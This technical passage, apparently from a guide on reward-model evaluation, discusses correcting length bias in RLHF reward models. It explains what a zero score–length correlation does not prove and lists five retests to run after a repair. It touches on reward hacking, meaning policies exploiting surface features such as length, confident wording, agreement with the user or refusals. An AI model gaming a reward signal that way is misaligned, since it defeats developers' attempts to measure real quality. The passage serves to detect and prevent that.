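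Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with enough measurements to rule out substitution. Twelve of the repairs improved the trained policy's quality, but their developers did not report whether other surface features changed. A developer may still reasonably accept a small side effect in exchange for better answers.

### What a correlation of zero proves

A correlation of zero between score and length rules out only an overall linear trend on the responses tested. The reward model may still prefer medium-length responses, or prefer longer responses on some kinds of prompts and shorter ones on others. If the calculation pools prompts, the model may also consistently prefer longer or shorter responses to the same prompt.

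A near-zero correlation between reward and length doesn't show that the reward model is good, since random scores also have a correlation of zero. Bu and colleagues' three repaired models all had correlations between −0.11 and −0.02, but the policies trained with them wrote responses averaging 125, 206 and 228 tokens and differed clearly in quality. Zero also isn't necessarily the right target, because people sometimes prefer longer answers for their content.

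### What to test again after a repair

The developer should run the same tests on the original and the repaired reward model, using prompts that played no part in fitting the repair:

1. Repeat the length tests within prompts, including the accuracy split and a plot of scores over several ranges of length. Padded and shortened versions of the same answer show whether the repair has created a preference for short responses.
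2. Measure accuracy separately on prompts that need long answers and prompts that need short ones. People should sort the prompts before seeing which response won, so that the groups don't depend on the labels.
3. Check other surface features, at least confident wording, agreement with the user, formatting and refusals. The responses should come from policies optimized against each reward model, because the original test responses may not reveal a new shortcut.
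4. Compare the spread of the scores, because a smaller spread strengthens the drift penalty relative to the reward and can change the policy by itself.
5. Train a policy briefly against each reward model and compare length and quality, with a judge that had no part in the repair. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two starting policies from different model families.

If quality falls, the developer can repeat the last test with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If one of these strengths improves the policy, the full correction was too large. If they all make it worse, the correction is probably removing something that people value in longer answers.
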